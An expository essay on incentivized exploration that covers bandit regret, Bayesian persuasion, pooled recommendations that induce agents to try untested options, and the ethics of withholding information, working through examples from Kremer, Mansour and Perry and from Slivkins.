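# Inducing Exploration by Withholding Information: Recommendation Mechanisms and AI Safety Testing

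## Why self-interested agents leave useful options untried

In economics and computer science, incentivized exploration is the problem of getting self-interested people to try uncertain options when the results would be useful to others. The difficulty is that the person who tries the option takes the risk, while others can benefit without taking it. Someone who eats at an unknown restaurant may get a bad meal, and everyone who later reads the review learns from it. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, points out that people making such choices both use information from those who chose before them and produce it for those who choose after. The same is true when people pick a film, a driving route or a doctor, or decide whether to join a medical trial, where the stakes are much higher. A safety test of an AI system has the same structure if one developer bears the burden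 of testing and others can use the result.

Information of this kind is a public good. People can benefit from it whether or not they helped produce it, so people left to themselves tend to produce too little. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"*, asked whether a party that sees everybody's results could correct the shortfall by choosing what to tell each person. They had companies such as the navigation service Waze in mind. To know how fast traffic is moving, Waze needs drivers on every road, and its president admitted that it sometimes recommends a route because it has no information about it. If it does this too often, drivers will stop using the service.

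### The two-option bandit problem

The mathematical core of the subject is the multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay out differently. The simplest version has two options and a fixed number of rounds, T. In each round, a decision-maker picks one option and receives a payoff, but learns nothing about what the other would have paid. Payoffs may vary by chance, but each option has a fixed average payoff, written μ₁ for the first and μ₂ for the second. Nobody knows these averages at the start.

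The problem first arose in the design of medical trials. A doctor who gives a patient the drug that looks worse on present evidence may harm that patient, but the result could help many later ones. Exploration means choosing an option that looks worse on present information but yields knowledge that is useful later, while exploitation means choosing the option that looks best. To judge which option looks best, a decision-maker starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for how good each option is, and revises it into a posterior as results come in. The prior mean of an option is the payoff the decision-maker expects from it before seeing any results.

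Researchers measure performance by regret, the total payoff lost compared with always choosing the option that is in fact best:

regret = T × max(μ₁, μ₂) − expected total payoff

If option 1 pays 0.5 on average, option 2 pays 0.6, and a thousand people all choose option 1, the regret is 100. The size of regret matters less than how it grows with T, the number of rounds. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2021) describes a simple algorithm that picks between the two options at random until the data show with high confidence which is better, and then stays with that one. Its regret grows no faster than the square root of T, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. No algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. If regret instead grows in proportion to T, the average loss per round never shrinks.

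### Agents who choose once, and a planner who sees every result

An algorithm that controls every choice can explore whenever exploration is worthwhile, but a review site can't, because its users make the choices. The basic model of incentivized exploration therefore separates the agents, who choose, from a planner, who informs them. T agents arrive one at a time, and each chooses one option, collects the payoff and leaves. They are myopic, meaning that each counts only the payoff of its one choice (agents who can wait for others' results behave differently). The planner observes every choice and payoff and sends each new agent a message, which is the agent's only source of information about the past.

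The planner wants to maximize the agents' total payoff. Before any results arrive, it commits to a disclosure policy, a rule for what it will tell each agent after each possible history. Agents know this policy, their own place in line and the prior, and they update their beliefs without error. By convention, option 1 has the higher prior mean. Most of these assumptions are idealized, particularly the assumption that all agents share one correct prior. Kremer and colleagues simplify further by assuming that each option always pays the same amount, so a single trial reveals its payoff. Slivkins also allows random payoffs.

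The planner and the agents usually prefer the same option. They disagree when trying an option would give one agent a poor payoff today but provide information useful to a thousand agents tomorrow. The planner would want that agent to try it, but a self-interested agent would refuse.

### Telling agents nothing, and telling them everything

Suppose first that the planner discloses nothing. Even late agents then know only the prior, so every agent chooses option 1, and option 2 stays untried no matter how badly option 1 has turned out.

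Full disclosure, the policy of telling every agent all past outcomes, can still leave options untried. Suppose each option's payoff is fixed. The first agent chooses option 1, which reveals its payoff. The second agent compares that payoff with the prior mean of option 2. If the payoff is higher, the second agent also chooses option 1 and learns nothing new, so every later agent faces the same comparison and option 2 is never tried.

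In an example from Kremer and colleagues, option 1's payoff is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 5, so its prior mean is 2. Option 2's payoff is equally likely to be anywhere between −5 and 5, so its prior mean is 0. Under full disclosure, the second agent tries option 2 only if option 1 paid zero or less, which happens one time in six. Otherwise, everyone stays with option 1 forever, and in a quarter of those cases option 2 would have paid more.

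Given these figures, agents receive 2 each on average with no disclosure, and about 2.25 with full disclosure and a long line of agents. If every agent got the better of the two options, the average would be 2.6. Full disclosure therefore closes less than half of the gap between no disclosure and this best case.

Disclosing thin evidence can also lead people to abandon an option. Kremer and colleagues mention an Israeli court order that made the government disclose the outcomes of child liver transplants in public hospitals. The figures were far from statistically significant, yet parents overwhelmingly chose to seek the operation abroad, and such transplants virtually stopped in Israel. The case illustrates the model but doesn't test it, because it doesn't show whether the parents were wrong. But once people stop using an option, it produces no new results that could correct a mistaken impression.

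### The theorem on greedy choice

Agents are more likely to try another option when payoffs are random. A single good meal does not prove that a restaurant is good, and as later agents keep going there, its average may fall enough that someone tries the place next door. But this may never happen, no matter how many agents there are.

Under full disclosure, the agents together behave like the greedy algorithm, which always exploits. Slivkins's chapter includes a general theorem, proved by Mark Sellke, that if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the probability that nobody ever chooses option 2 is at least the difference between the two prior means. So if people expect 0.7 from option 1 and 0.5 from option 2, there is at least a one-in-five chance that option 2 is never tried, however many agents there are. The theorem holds for any prior, including those under which one option's results give information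 about the other.

The proof tracks the expected advantage of option 1 over option 2, given all results so far. This estimate starts at 0.2, and an agent chooses option 2 only if it has fallen to zero or below. Each new result can raise or lower the estimate, but agents never expect it to change on average, because if they expected the next result to lower it, they would have lowered it already. This makes the sequence of estimates a martingale. The standard example is a gambler's fortune in a fair game. If the game has a fixed latest end, the gambler cannot change the expected winnings by choosing when to quit.

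We now stop the sequence when an agent first chooses option 2, or after the last agent if none does. By the gambler's rule, the average value at the stopping point is still 0.2. If an agent chose option 2, the value at that point is zero or negative. If none did, the value is at most 1, because payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The average can therefore be 0.2 only if the probability that no agent chooses option 2 is at least 0.2.

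In the example with fixed payoffs, the expected advantage of option 1 starts at 2. After the first result, it is positive five times in six, with an average of 2.5, and negative one time in six, with an average of −0.5, so the weighted average is still 2. Rescaling the payoffs to run from 0 to 1 gives prior means of exactly 0.7 and 0.5, so by the theorem, the chance that option 2 goes untried is at least 20 percent. The actual chance is 83 percent, which shows that the theorem's lower bound can be far below the true figure. When the two prior means are nearly equal, the bound is close to zero and gives little information.

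Leaving option 2 untried does harm only if it is the better option. Slivkins shows how this can happen when the two priors are independent, meaning that results from one option carry no information about the other. Whether anyone tries option 2 then depends only on how option 1 has performed, so option 2 is as likely to be excellent when nobody tries it as when somebody does. As long as each prior gives some weight to every range of payoffs, there is a fixed positive chance that all agents stay with the worse option, and regret then grows in proportion to the number of agents. The agents have the same information as the simple algorithm above, but they do worse because none of them has a reason to try option 2 when the algorithm would.

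### How far the failure extends

Real people are not perfect Bayesians, but their biases may not produce enough exploration to help those who choose later. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a mathematical model in which each agent can value an option at any figure within a margin of error around its average payoff so far. This covers optimists and pessimists, people who give recent reviews more weight, and people who choose partly at random. If the margin's width is fixed in statistical terms, there is a positive chance that all but a few agents choose the worse option, and adding more agents does not remove that chance. Pessimistic agents fail in much the same way as unbiased ones.

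More initial data helps, but slowly. When the two options are close in quality and agents are unbiased, the lower bound on the chance of failure is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of early samples, so a hundred times as many samples reduce it only tenfold. Extremely optimistic agents help more. Banihashem and colleagues found that a small but constant share of them is enough to reduce regret to the best achievable rate, because they keep sampling the better option until everyone else can see its quality. The researchers do not claim that such agents are typical.

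People who choose more than once have a reason of their own to explore, since they can use what they learn. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, gave each agent a short run of consecutive decisions, as when someone prompts an AI system several times to produce a CV and shares the experience with others. If payoffs are fixed and an agent with two tries cares only about the better one, the first agent tries both options and everybody then knows both. But if payoffs are random and each try has a small cost, regret still grows in proportion to the number of agents for any fixed number of decisions per agent, whether agents care about the sum of their payoffs, the best of them or the worst. A good option that does badly in its first few trials can look so poor that no agent with a short run of decisions finds another trial worthwhile.

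Greedy choice sometimes succeeds. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) proved in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* that, when there are finitely many possibilities for the options' average rewards, it succeeds from any starting data exactly when there is no decoy. Suppose option 1's average reward is 0.6 and option 2's is 0.8, but agents also consider it possible that the averages are 0.6 and 0.4. That second possibility is a decoy, because experience with option 1 can't distinguish it from the truth. With some probability, the greedy algorithm then keeps choosing option 1 forever. If agents instead know that the two averages add up to 1.4, they can infer option 2's average from option 1's, and they switch to option 2.

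Differences in users' tastes can also produce exploration. If some diners love spice and others avoid it, each group visits restaurants that the other would skip, and their combined reviews cover more restaurants than either group's alone. This can replace deliberate exploration only if tastes vary enough and payoffs depend on them in a simple, known way, such as linearly. Under looser assumptions about payoffs, greedy choice fails in almost all cases, even with varied users. However, the probability of getting stuck may be very small, and Slivkins and colleagues note that large-scale experiments have given mixed results, with greedy choice performing well in some settings. How much a given market would gain from a planner is therefore partly an empirical question.

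When agents get stuck, a planner with money can pay them to explore, and a separate line of research studies such payments. The mechanisms described here use only information. The planner knows more than any single agent, so it can make recommendations that agents expect to gain from following, even though some of the recommendations are exploratory.

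## How withheld results can make an unpromising option worth trying

Suppose one agent has already tried option 1, and only the planner knows how it turned out. The next agent would also choose option 1, because its prior mean is higher. The planner can't change either option's reward, but it controls what the agent learns about option 1. Bad news about option 1 makes option 2 look better by comparison, so the planner can send one message whenever the news is bad and occasionally send the same message when the news is good. An agent who receives it will still think option 1 probably did badly. Economists call it pooling when a sender uses the same message in different circumstances, so that the receiver can't tell which one holds.

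In an example based on a theorem in Slivkins's chapter, option 1 always pays the same amount, which is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, so its prior mean is 0.5. Option 2 has a prior mean of 0.4, and option 1's payoff carries no information about it. Under full disclosure, the second agent tries option 2 only if option 1 paid 0.2, which happens half the time.

Suppose 80 towns each face this problem separately, and option 1 yielded 0.2 in 40 of them and 0.8 in the other 40. The planner recommends option 2 in all 40 towns where option 1 yielded 0.2, and in ten randomly chosen towns where it yielded 0.8. It recommends option 1 in the remaining 30. An agent who is recommended option 2 knows that its town is one of these 50, but not which. Across the 50 towns, option 1 yields (40 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8) / 50 = 0.32 on average. Option 2 still has an expected reward of 0.4, so the agent tries it.

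Agents now try option 2 in 50 towns instead of 40. In the ten extra towns, the agent gives up a guaranteed payoff of 0.8 for an expected payoff of 0.4, and would have refused if it had known this.

### When a recommendation is worth following

A recommendation is incentive-compatible if an agent who knows the planner's policy expects to gain, or at least not lose, by following it. Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, state the condition in this form:

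E[μᵢ | the planner recommends i] ≥ E[μⱼ | the planner recommends i], for all options i and j

Here μᵢ is the average payoff of option i, E means expected value, and the vertical bar means "given that". The agent calculates both sides from the prior and the planner's policy, assuming that earlier agents followed their own recommendations. In the 50 towns, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.32.

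With two options, the planner needs to check the condition only for option 2. Before any recommendation, the agent expects option 1 to be better by 0.1. If option 2 is at least as good on average when the planner recommends it, option 1 must be better by more than 0.1 on average when the planner recommends option 1, because the overall average is 0.1.

Mansour and colleagues require that an agent who knows the planner's policy can't expect to do better by choosing an option other than the one recommended. With three or more options, this is stricter than requiring that agents who follow recommendations do as well as agents who ignore them. Suppose a review site recommends restaurant B only when it has learned that A is bad and C is superb. A diner who would otherwise have gone to A gains by going to B, but a diner who knows the site's policy can infer that C is better still and will go there.

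### Why bare recommendations are enough

A planner could send more than the name of an option, such as star ratings or a selection of past results. In the basic model, a recommendation alone can achieve anything these richer messages can. This is a version of the revelation principle, a standard tool in mechanism design.

Suppose a site rates a new restaurant from one to five stars, and a diner would try it at four or five stars but not at three or fewer. The site could replace the two highest ratings with "try it" and the other three with "stay with the old restaurant". A diner who sees "try it" knows only that the rating would have been four or five. Trying the restaurant is the better choice at either rating, so the diner doesn't need to know which one it was. Every diner chooses as before, and the new policy is incentive-compatible by construction.

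But adding detail to a recommendation can stop agents from following it. If the planner in the 80 towns also published option 1's payoff, agents in the ten extra towns would stop exploring. Theorists therefore look for the best policy among those that only give recommendations.

The argument relies on two assumptions that may not hold in practice. First, the site must know diners' prior so that it can predict how they would respond to each rating and translate ratings into recommendations. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) relaxes this kind of assumption by studying a sender who has only some data about the prior and looks for the policy that does best in the worst case across all priors that fit the data. Second, the argument assumes that people follow a recommendation as readily as they would act on the evidence behind it. Slivkins notes that real people may be reluctant to follow a recommendation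 that comes without evidence, or may dislike being singled out for exploration.

### How far a planner can push a rational agent

Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) provides the tools for working out how many of the good-news towns the planner can add before agents stop listening. They asked how much a sender can influence a rational receiver by choosing what information to provide, when the receiver knows that the sender is trying to influence the decision.

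Their main example is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses the investigation's tests and witnesses but must report the result honestly. If the investigation reveals nothing, the judge acquits everyone, and if it reveals everything, the judge convicts only the 30 guilty defendants.

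The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts all 60. Even knowing these numbers, the judge can't do better by ignoring the evidence.

Under any such policy, the receiver's posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to the prior. After an incriminating result, which occurs 60 percent of the time, the judge puts the probability of guilt at 0.5. After an exonerating result, the judge puts it at zero. The average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the share of defendants who are guilty. The running estimate in the theorem on greedy choice was a martingale for the same reason. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is the only limit rationality imposes, because some policy produces any distribution of posteriors that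 averages to the prior.

The sender can gain from this because a decision changes only when a belief crosses a threshold. A judge acquits whether they think guilt is 30 percent likely or are certain of innocence, so the prosecutor loses nothing by making the judge more confident that some defendants are innocent. Doing so allows the prosecutor to make the judge just suspicious enough of the others to convict.

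The planner can apply the same reasoning to option 1. Let p be the probability that it recommends option 2. The agent's expectation of option 1 must average to 0.5 over the two recommendations:

p × (expectation after "option 2") + (1 − p) × (expectation after "option 1") = 0.5

The probability p is largest when both expectations are as high as possible. After "option 2", the expectation can't exceed 0.4, because the agent would then refuse, and after "option 1" it can't exceed 0.8, which is option 1's maximum payoff. These values give p = (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.75.

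In the 80 towns, this means recommending option 2 in 20 of the good-news towns instead of 10. Across the 60 towns where the planner now recommends option 2, option 1 pays (40 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.8) / 60 = 0.4 on average, so agents are indifferent. Slivkins assumes that indifferent agents choose option 1, so a planner can get arbitrarily close to 0.75 but can't reach it. If the planner also recommends option 2 in a 21st good-news town, option 1 looks better to agents who receive that recommendation. Agents in all 61 towns then refuse, including the 40 who would have gained by following it.

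More generally, suppose option 1 pays either a low amount L or a high amount H, and the two options have prior means m₁ and m₂. If m₂ lies between L and m₁, Slivkins proves that the highest achievable chance of exploration is (H − m₁) / (H − m₂). Under full disclosure the chance is (H − m₁) / (H − L), which is lower unless m₂ equals L. The less promising option 2 looks, the less a planner can improve on full disclosure. If m₂ were 0.25 instead of 0.4, the best policy would raise the chance only from 50 to about 55 percent.

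These results depend on the planner committing in advance to how it will choose its message. A planner free to choose its message after seeing good news would always recommend option 2, and agents who foresaw this would ignore the recommendation.

### Hiding a little exploration in honest advice

Finding the best policy is easy when option 1 has two possible payoffs, but hard when payoffs are random and the planner has a long record of results. Slivkins describes a simpler method called hidden persuasion. With a small probability ε, the planner recommends whatever it wants the agent to do. Otherwise, it recommends the option that looks best given its information. The agent hears only the recommendation, so it can't tell how the planner chose it.

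How small must ε be? Let G be the expected advantage of option 2 over option 1, given everything the planner knows. In the example, G is 0.2 after bad news about option 1 and −0.4 after good news. The method is incentive-compatible if

ε < ⅓ × E[max(G, 0)]

max(G, 0) equals G when option 2 looks better and zero otherwise. Its expected value, A, is how much an agent gains on average from honest advice to switch to option 2. In the example, A is half of 0.2, or 0.1. B is how much an agent would lose on average if the planner recommended option 2 every time it looked worse. Here B is half of 0.4, or 0.2.

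Honest recommendations of option 2 yield an expected gain of (1 − ε) × A, while exploratory ones yield an expected loss of at most ε × B. The gain outweighs the loss whenever ε is less than A / (A + B), so an agent told to choose option 2 will do so. Since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, A + B is at most 1, so ε = A / 3 is always small enough.

This bound is cautious. In the example, it limits ε to just under 1/30, while a planner that always recommends option 2 when exploring could raise ε to 1/2, which would recover the best policy. But the general bound holds whatever the planner wants to recommend and however complicated its information is.

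The cost to the agent also differs greatly between policies:

| Policy | Chance that the agent tries option 2 | Agent's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0% | 0.50 |
| Full disclosure | 50% | 0.60 |
| Hidden persuasion, ε just under 1/30 | about 52% | about 0.59 |
| Pooling in 10 of the 40 good-news towns | 62.5% | 0.55 |
| Pooling in almost 20 of the 40 | almost 75% | just over 0.50 |

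Full disclosure is best for this agent. As the planner explores more, the agent's payoff falls towards 0.50, the payoff it would get with no information. At that limit, the planner has used the full value of its information to induce exploration. Hidden persuasion leaves the agent with most of that value but produces little exploration per agent, so it is useful mainly when many agents arrive in sequence.

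Mansour and colleagues use a version with groups. Once the planner has enough results for option 1, it picks one agent at random from each group to explore option 2 and gives the rest honest advice. Each group must be large enough that an agent told to choose option 2 thinks the advice is likely enough to be honest. By their formula, the smallest group in the example has two members. If option 2's prior mean were 0.25, the group would need 11, because honest advice to switch would be much less valuable to an agent. If no result could make option 2 look better, no group would be large enough.

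### Whether this is deception

In the ten extra towns, the planner sends agents to an option that it expects to yield half as much as the one they would have chosen. Many people would call this deception. Sobel's definitions in *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019) help to assess that charge. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, given the accepted meaning of the words. A statement may also be true without being the whole truth. A message is deceptive if it leaves the listener's beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have.

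The planner never has to misreport a payoff, for example by saying "option 1 paid 0.2" when it paid 0.8. It does have to withhold option 1's payoff, but withholding it would not be enough to get anyone to explore. People try option 2 because of the pooled recommendations, and whether those are lies depends on what people take them to mean. If "we recommend option 2" means that the results favor option 2, the planner lies in the ten extra towns. The statement is true if it means that people who know the planner's policy can expect not to lose by trying option 2.

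Under Sobel's definition, the recommendation is deceptive in those towns on either reading. Option 1 actually pays 0.8 there. An agent thought this 50 percent likely before hearing the recommendation and thinks it 20 percent likely afterwards. If the planner had recommended option 1, the agent would have been certain of it. Sobel classes an example with the same structure as deceptive, even though the listener knows the sender's strategy and reasons correctly.

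Some philosophers of signaling take a more lenient view of messages that the receiver has learned to allow for. A forum post, *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, imagines a species of firefly that has adapted to predators copying its mating flash. A firefly approaches an area that holds a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and otherwise nothing. A flash rules out an empty area, so it raises the probability of a predator from 1/6 to 1/3. When a predator is there, its false flash has therefore made the firefly's estimate of the danger more accurate. The post quotes Don Fallis and Peter Lewis, who conclude that such a signal is not really deceptive.

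This defense doesn't work for the planner. Its exploratory recommendation lowers the probability the agent assigns to the truth from 50 to 20 percent, even after the agent accounts for the policy.

A better reply is that the agents know the policy and expect no loss from obeying it. Mansour and colleagues describe this as a guarantee of fairness. Each agent can ignore the recommendation and choose the option with the highest prior mean, so experimentation does not reduce any agent's expected payoff below what it could get alone.

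Whether people know about the policy also matters morally. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, argues that deliberately hiding relevant evidence to persuade someone usually wrongs them by disrespecting their consent and their ability to think and decide for themselves. That charge is harder to sustain if the person has good reason to expect evidence to be withheld, as jurors do when they know that the rules of evidence keep some facts from them. Breakey also proposes a "sunlight test", which a practice fails if it works only when the other person doesn't understand it. The planner's policy passes, at least in the model, because agents follow it while fully understanding how it works.

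In one respect, though, the planner compares unfavorably with Breakey's persuader. The persuader sincerely believes the conclusion that the hidden evidence might undermine, while a planner that recommends option 2 after good news about option 1 believes that the agent it is advising would do better to refuse.

The reply also measures loss relative to what agents would get with no information. Agents in the 80 towns do at least that well, but under the policy with ten extra towns they get 0.55 on average, when the planner could have given them 0.60 by telling them what it knew. Whether this wrongs them depends partly on whether they had any claim to the planner's information, which is not a mathematical question. A favorable average also does not compensate the agents in the ten towns, who each give up 0.8 for the benefit of people who come later.

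Finally, the reply applies only to people who know the policy. Mansour and colleagues assume that agents trust the planner to carry out its policy, and that they can either verify that obeying is in their interest or trust that it is. The researchers cite medical trials as a setting where withholding results is already accepted. As they understand the rules, informed consent does not require investigators to reveal outcomes while a trial is under way, and doing so could bias patients and doctors towards whichever treatment was ahead. But patients in a trial know that they are taking part in an experiment. The reply does not cover a driver who assumes that a navigation app always suggests the fastest known route, because that driver has not agreed to explore.

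## The best recommendations when agents act one after another

In the 80 towns example, the planner had one agent to persuade and knew only option 1's payoff. When agents arrive one after another, the planner can also learn option 2's payoff, because an earlier agent may have tried it. A later agent who is told to take option 2 may then be getting advice based on a completed trial, which makes the agent more willing to risk being the one who tries it first. Kremer and colleagues worked out the best policy for this planner. They note that a version with only two agents would be very similar to Kamenica and Gentzkow's persuasion problem, and that the new part of their problem begins with the third agent.

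Kremer and colleagues' main model keeps the basic model's assumptions, with two options whose rewards, R1 and R2, are fixed and independent. They think a commercial site may have nearly the same aim as the planner. TripAdvisor, for example, earns money from advertising, so it wants many visitors, and they argue that it attracts the most by serving the average visitor well. That is plausible, though a site could also gain from steering visitors towards its advertisers.

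### Two reasons to hear "option 2"

In the example from the first section, R1 is spread evenly from −1 to 5 and R2 from −5 to 5, so the prior means are 2 and 0. Full disclosure leads to exploration one time in six.

Suppose the planner instead keeps R1 secret and recommends option 2 to the second agent whenever R1 is 1 or less. An agent who hears this recommendation infers that R1 lies between −1 and 1, so it expects zero from either option and loses nothing by following the advice. The chance of exploration doubles to one in three. This is the same kind of pooling as in the towns, but because R1 can take any value in a range, the planner only has to choose a cutoff and doesn't need to pick some good-news cases at random.

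The planner may recommend option 2 to the third agent for either of two reasons, and the agent can't tell which applies. If R1 was 1 or less, the second agent has tried option 2, and the planner recommends it again if it turned out to be better. If R1 was somewhat above 1, nobody has tried option 2 yet, and the planner wants the third agent to do so.

The planner can use the third agent as an explorer for values of R1 up to about 2.46. At that limit, about 41 percent of the third agents who hear "option 2" are getting tested advice, which earns them 2.53 more than option 1 on average. The other 59 percent are explorers, who lose 1.73 on average. The expected gain and loss cancel out, so a rational agent is willing to follow the recommendation even though it is probably an explorer.

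The same balance applies to every later agent. Agent t follows a recommendation of option 2 if

E[R2 − R1; option 2 is tested and better] ≥ E[R1 − μ₂; agent t is the explorer]

Here μ₂ is the prior mean of option 2, and E[X; event] is the average of X, counting X as zero when the event doesn't occur. The left side is the expected gain from informed advice, and the right side is the expected loss from being the explorer.

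Once the planner knows both payoffs, it should recommend the better option to everyone who follows. This gives later agents the highest possible payoff and increases the left side of the condition, which makes exploration easier to induce. The planner should also have each agent explore as much as that agent will accept before turning to the next. If agent 3 would accept a little more exploration, the planner can give agent 3 some of the cases reserved for agent 4. In those cases, agent 4 gets the better of two known options instead of testing one.

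Exploration can start only if R1 might be lower than μ₂. In the example, if option 1 were certain to give a reward above 0, the second agent would refuse option 2 whatever the planner recommended. Every later agent would know this, so nobody would ever explore.

### Why the planner starts with the lowest payoffs

The planner must still decide which agent should explore at which values of R1. Kremer and colleagues prove that the best policy uses a rising sequence of thresholds. The second agent explores if R1 is below the first threshold, the third agent explores if R1 is between the first and second thresholds, and so on.

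To see why, suppose option 1 yields r. In the example, option 2 beats r with probability (5 − r)/10, by an average of (5 − r)/2 when it does. Trying option 2 is therefore worth (5 − r)²/20 to each later agent. As R1 increases from 2 to 4, this value falls from 0.45 to 0.05, while the explorer's average loss rises from 2 to 4.

Now suppose a planner has the third agent explore when R1 is close to 4 and leaves the cases close to 2 to the fourth agent. The planner could swap these cases. The expected loss from exploring is half as large when R1 is close to 2, so the third agent can take on twice as many of those cases as it gives up, and both agents' total expected losses from exploring stay the same. The swap leaves no other agent worse off, and the fourth agent gains because it now gets tested advice in the cases close to 2, which are twice as common and where a trial is worth nine times as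 much.

Kremer and colleagues show that such a swap is possible whenever an earlier agent explores at higher values of R1 than a later one. The swap keeps every recommendation incentive-compatible and raises the total payoff, so the best policy must be one with rising thresholds, where no such swap is possible.

### The thresholds in the example

Let a be the threshold of the agent before, so that someone has already tried option 2 if R1 was a or less. Let b be the next agent's threshold. For the example, the two sides of the condition become

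gain(a) = (216 − (5 − a)³) / 360

loss(a, b) = (b² − a²) / 12

The first expression adds up (5 − r)²/20 over all values of R1 from −1 to a, and the second adds up the explorer's loss over all values from a to b. Setting the two equal gives

b² = a² + 12 × gain(a)

The second agent's threshold is 1, for which the gain is 0.422. The third agent's threshold is therefore the square root of 1 + 5.07, or 2.46. Putting each new threshold back into the formula gives 3.57 for the fourth agent, 4.45 for the fifth, and 5.20 for the sixth. Option 1's payoff can't exceed 5, so the sixth agent covers all the remaining cases.

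| Agent | Explores if R1 is | Chance of being the explorer | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 or less | 33.3% | 2.00 |
| 3 | between 1 and 2.46 | 24.4% | 2.00 |
| 4 | between 2.46 and 3.57 | 18.4% | 2.00 |
| 5 | between 3.57 and 4.45 | 14.8% | 2.00 |
| 6 | above 4.45 | 9.1% | 2.17 |
| 7 and later | never | 0% | 2.60 |

In any one line, exactly one of these agents is the first to try option 2. Agents 2 to 5 expect a payoff of 2, the same as they would get by ignoring the planner and choosing option 1. From the seventh agent on, everyone gets the better option.

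Agents 2 to 5 are therefore indifferent when they hear "option 2", and the policy works only if indifferent agents comply. Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026), in *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, list this among the strong assumptions of the classic model, along with a prior that everyone shares and agents who know only what the planner tells them. In this example, assuming that indifferent agents comply is the least troubling of the three, because a planner could lower the first four thresholds slightly to give those agents a positive reason to comply, and the sixth agent could still cover the rest.

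The published paper gives different numbers for the same example. Kremer and colleagues write the third agent's threshold as 1 + x and report that x is 2.23, so the threshold is 3.23. In their solution, the fourth agent covers all the remaining cases. The difference comes from a missing factor of one-half in their appendix. They correctly calculate that advice to choose option 2, when based on the second agent's trial, is worth 38/15, or about 2.53, to a third agent who receives it. To find the expected gain, they multiply this by the probability that the second agent has tried option 2. They should also have multiplied by one-half, because the third agent receives that advice only if option 2 also turned out to be better, which happens half the time.

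With the factor restored, x is 1.46 and the threshold is 2.46, as the general formula requires. The appendix also contains a smaller error, since its equation gives 2.34 when solved, not 2.23. Leaving out the corresponding probability for the fourth agent would make that agent seem able to cover everything up to 5, which may explain why the published example ends there. The 2013 working paper by Kremer and colleagues contains the same calculation.

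If a planner used the printed threshold, a third agent who heard "option 2" would expect to lose about 0.68 by following the advice, so it would refuse. The mistake affects only the illustration, not the proof that thresholds are optimal.

### When few agents remain

The thresholds above assume an endless line, in which a trial is always worthwhile because so many agents can use the result. In a short line, the explorer's loss may exceed everything that later agents could gain. For a line of T agents, Kremer and colleagues therefore add a cutoff θ for each agent t, which solves

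(T − t) × E[max(R2 − θ, 0)] = θ − μ₂

The left side is the expected gain to the T − t later agents, and the right side is the explorer's expected loss. If R1 is above the cutoff θ, the planner shouldn't ask agent t to explore, even if the agent would agree. The planner uses the lower of this cutoff and the threshold from the endless line. The paper describes the cutoff as increasing along the line, but the equation implies that it falls, because later explorers have fewer agents after them who can benefit.

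With ten agents in the example, exploration ends with the third agent, whose cutoff of 2.39 is slightly below the 2.46 it would accept. If option 1's reward is above 2.39, which happens 44 percent of the time, nobody tries option 2. With 100 agents, exploration ends with the fifth agent at a cutoff of 4.07, and the chance that option 2 goes untried falls to 15 percent. With 1,000 agents, it ends with the sixth at 4.69, and the chance falls to 5 percent.

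Most of this restraint would remain even if agents had to obey. The best result a planner could reach in that case is called the first-best. In a line of ten, it would have the second agent try option 2 only if R1 was 2.5 or less. Agents' freedom to refuse barely changes how often exploration happens, but it delays some of it. The second agent will explore only if R1 is 1 or less, so the planner must leave exploration at higher values to the third.

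### How much the line loses

The planner needs only a limited number of potential explorers, however many agents are in line. Kremer and colleagues prove this by comparing the total loss exploration imposes with the loss each agent will accept.

The second agent loses nothing on average by exploring. If the planner wants a trial at every possible value of R1, the agents after it must together accept an expected loss of μ₁ − μ₂, which is 2 in the example. Each of them accepts a loss equal to its expected gain from tested advice. That gain is smallest for the third agent, at 0.42, and rises for later agents as the planner becomes better informed. Because the total loss is fixed and each agent accepts at least 0.42 of it, a few agents are enough to cover it.

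Kremer and colleagues state the bound as (μ₁ − μ₂)/α, where α is the third agent's gain. That would end exploration by the fourth agent in the example, but it can last until the sixth. Their proof supports a slightly weaker bound of 3 + (μ₁ − μ₂)/α. The extra 3 accounts for the first agent, who never explores, the second, who loses nothing on average by exploring, and the last explorer, who may have only a small portion of the exploration left to do. In the example, this gives at most seven agents. The corrected bound still doesn't depend on the length of the line, which is what matters for the result.

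The total loss relative to the first-best is therefore also bounded, so the average loss per agent shrinks in proportion to 1/T. In the example, if the line is long, a planner who could give orders would have the second agent try option 2 for almost any value of R1. Recommendations also get option 2 tried, but up to four agents later, and this delay lowers the whole line's expected payoff by only about 0.23 in total. The delay is longest when R1 is high, which is when option 2 is least likely to be better.

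Regret is larger because it includes the loss from the trial itself. It totals about 3.4 for the entire line under the threshold policy. Under full disclosure, every agent from the third on loses about 0.35 on average, so a line of 1,000 agents loses almost 350.

These figures depend on fixed payoffs. Kremer and colleagues also adapt the thresholds to random payoffs, for which the average loss shrinks more slowly. In *Optimal Algorithm for Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Exploration*, Cohen and Mansour (2019) find the best policy for more than two options when the possible payoffs are tightly restricted.

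### Agents who do not know their place in line

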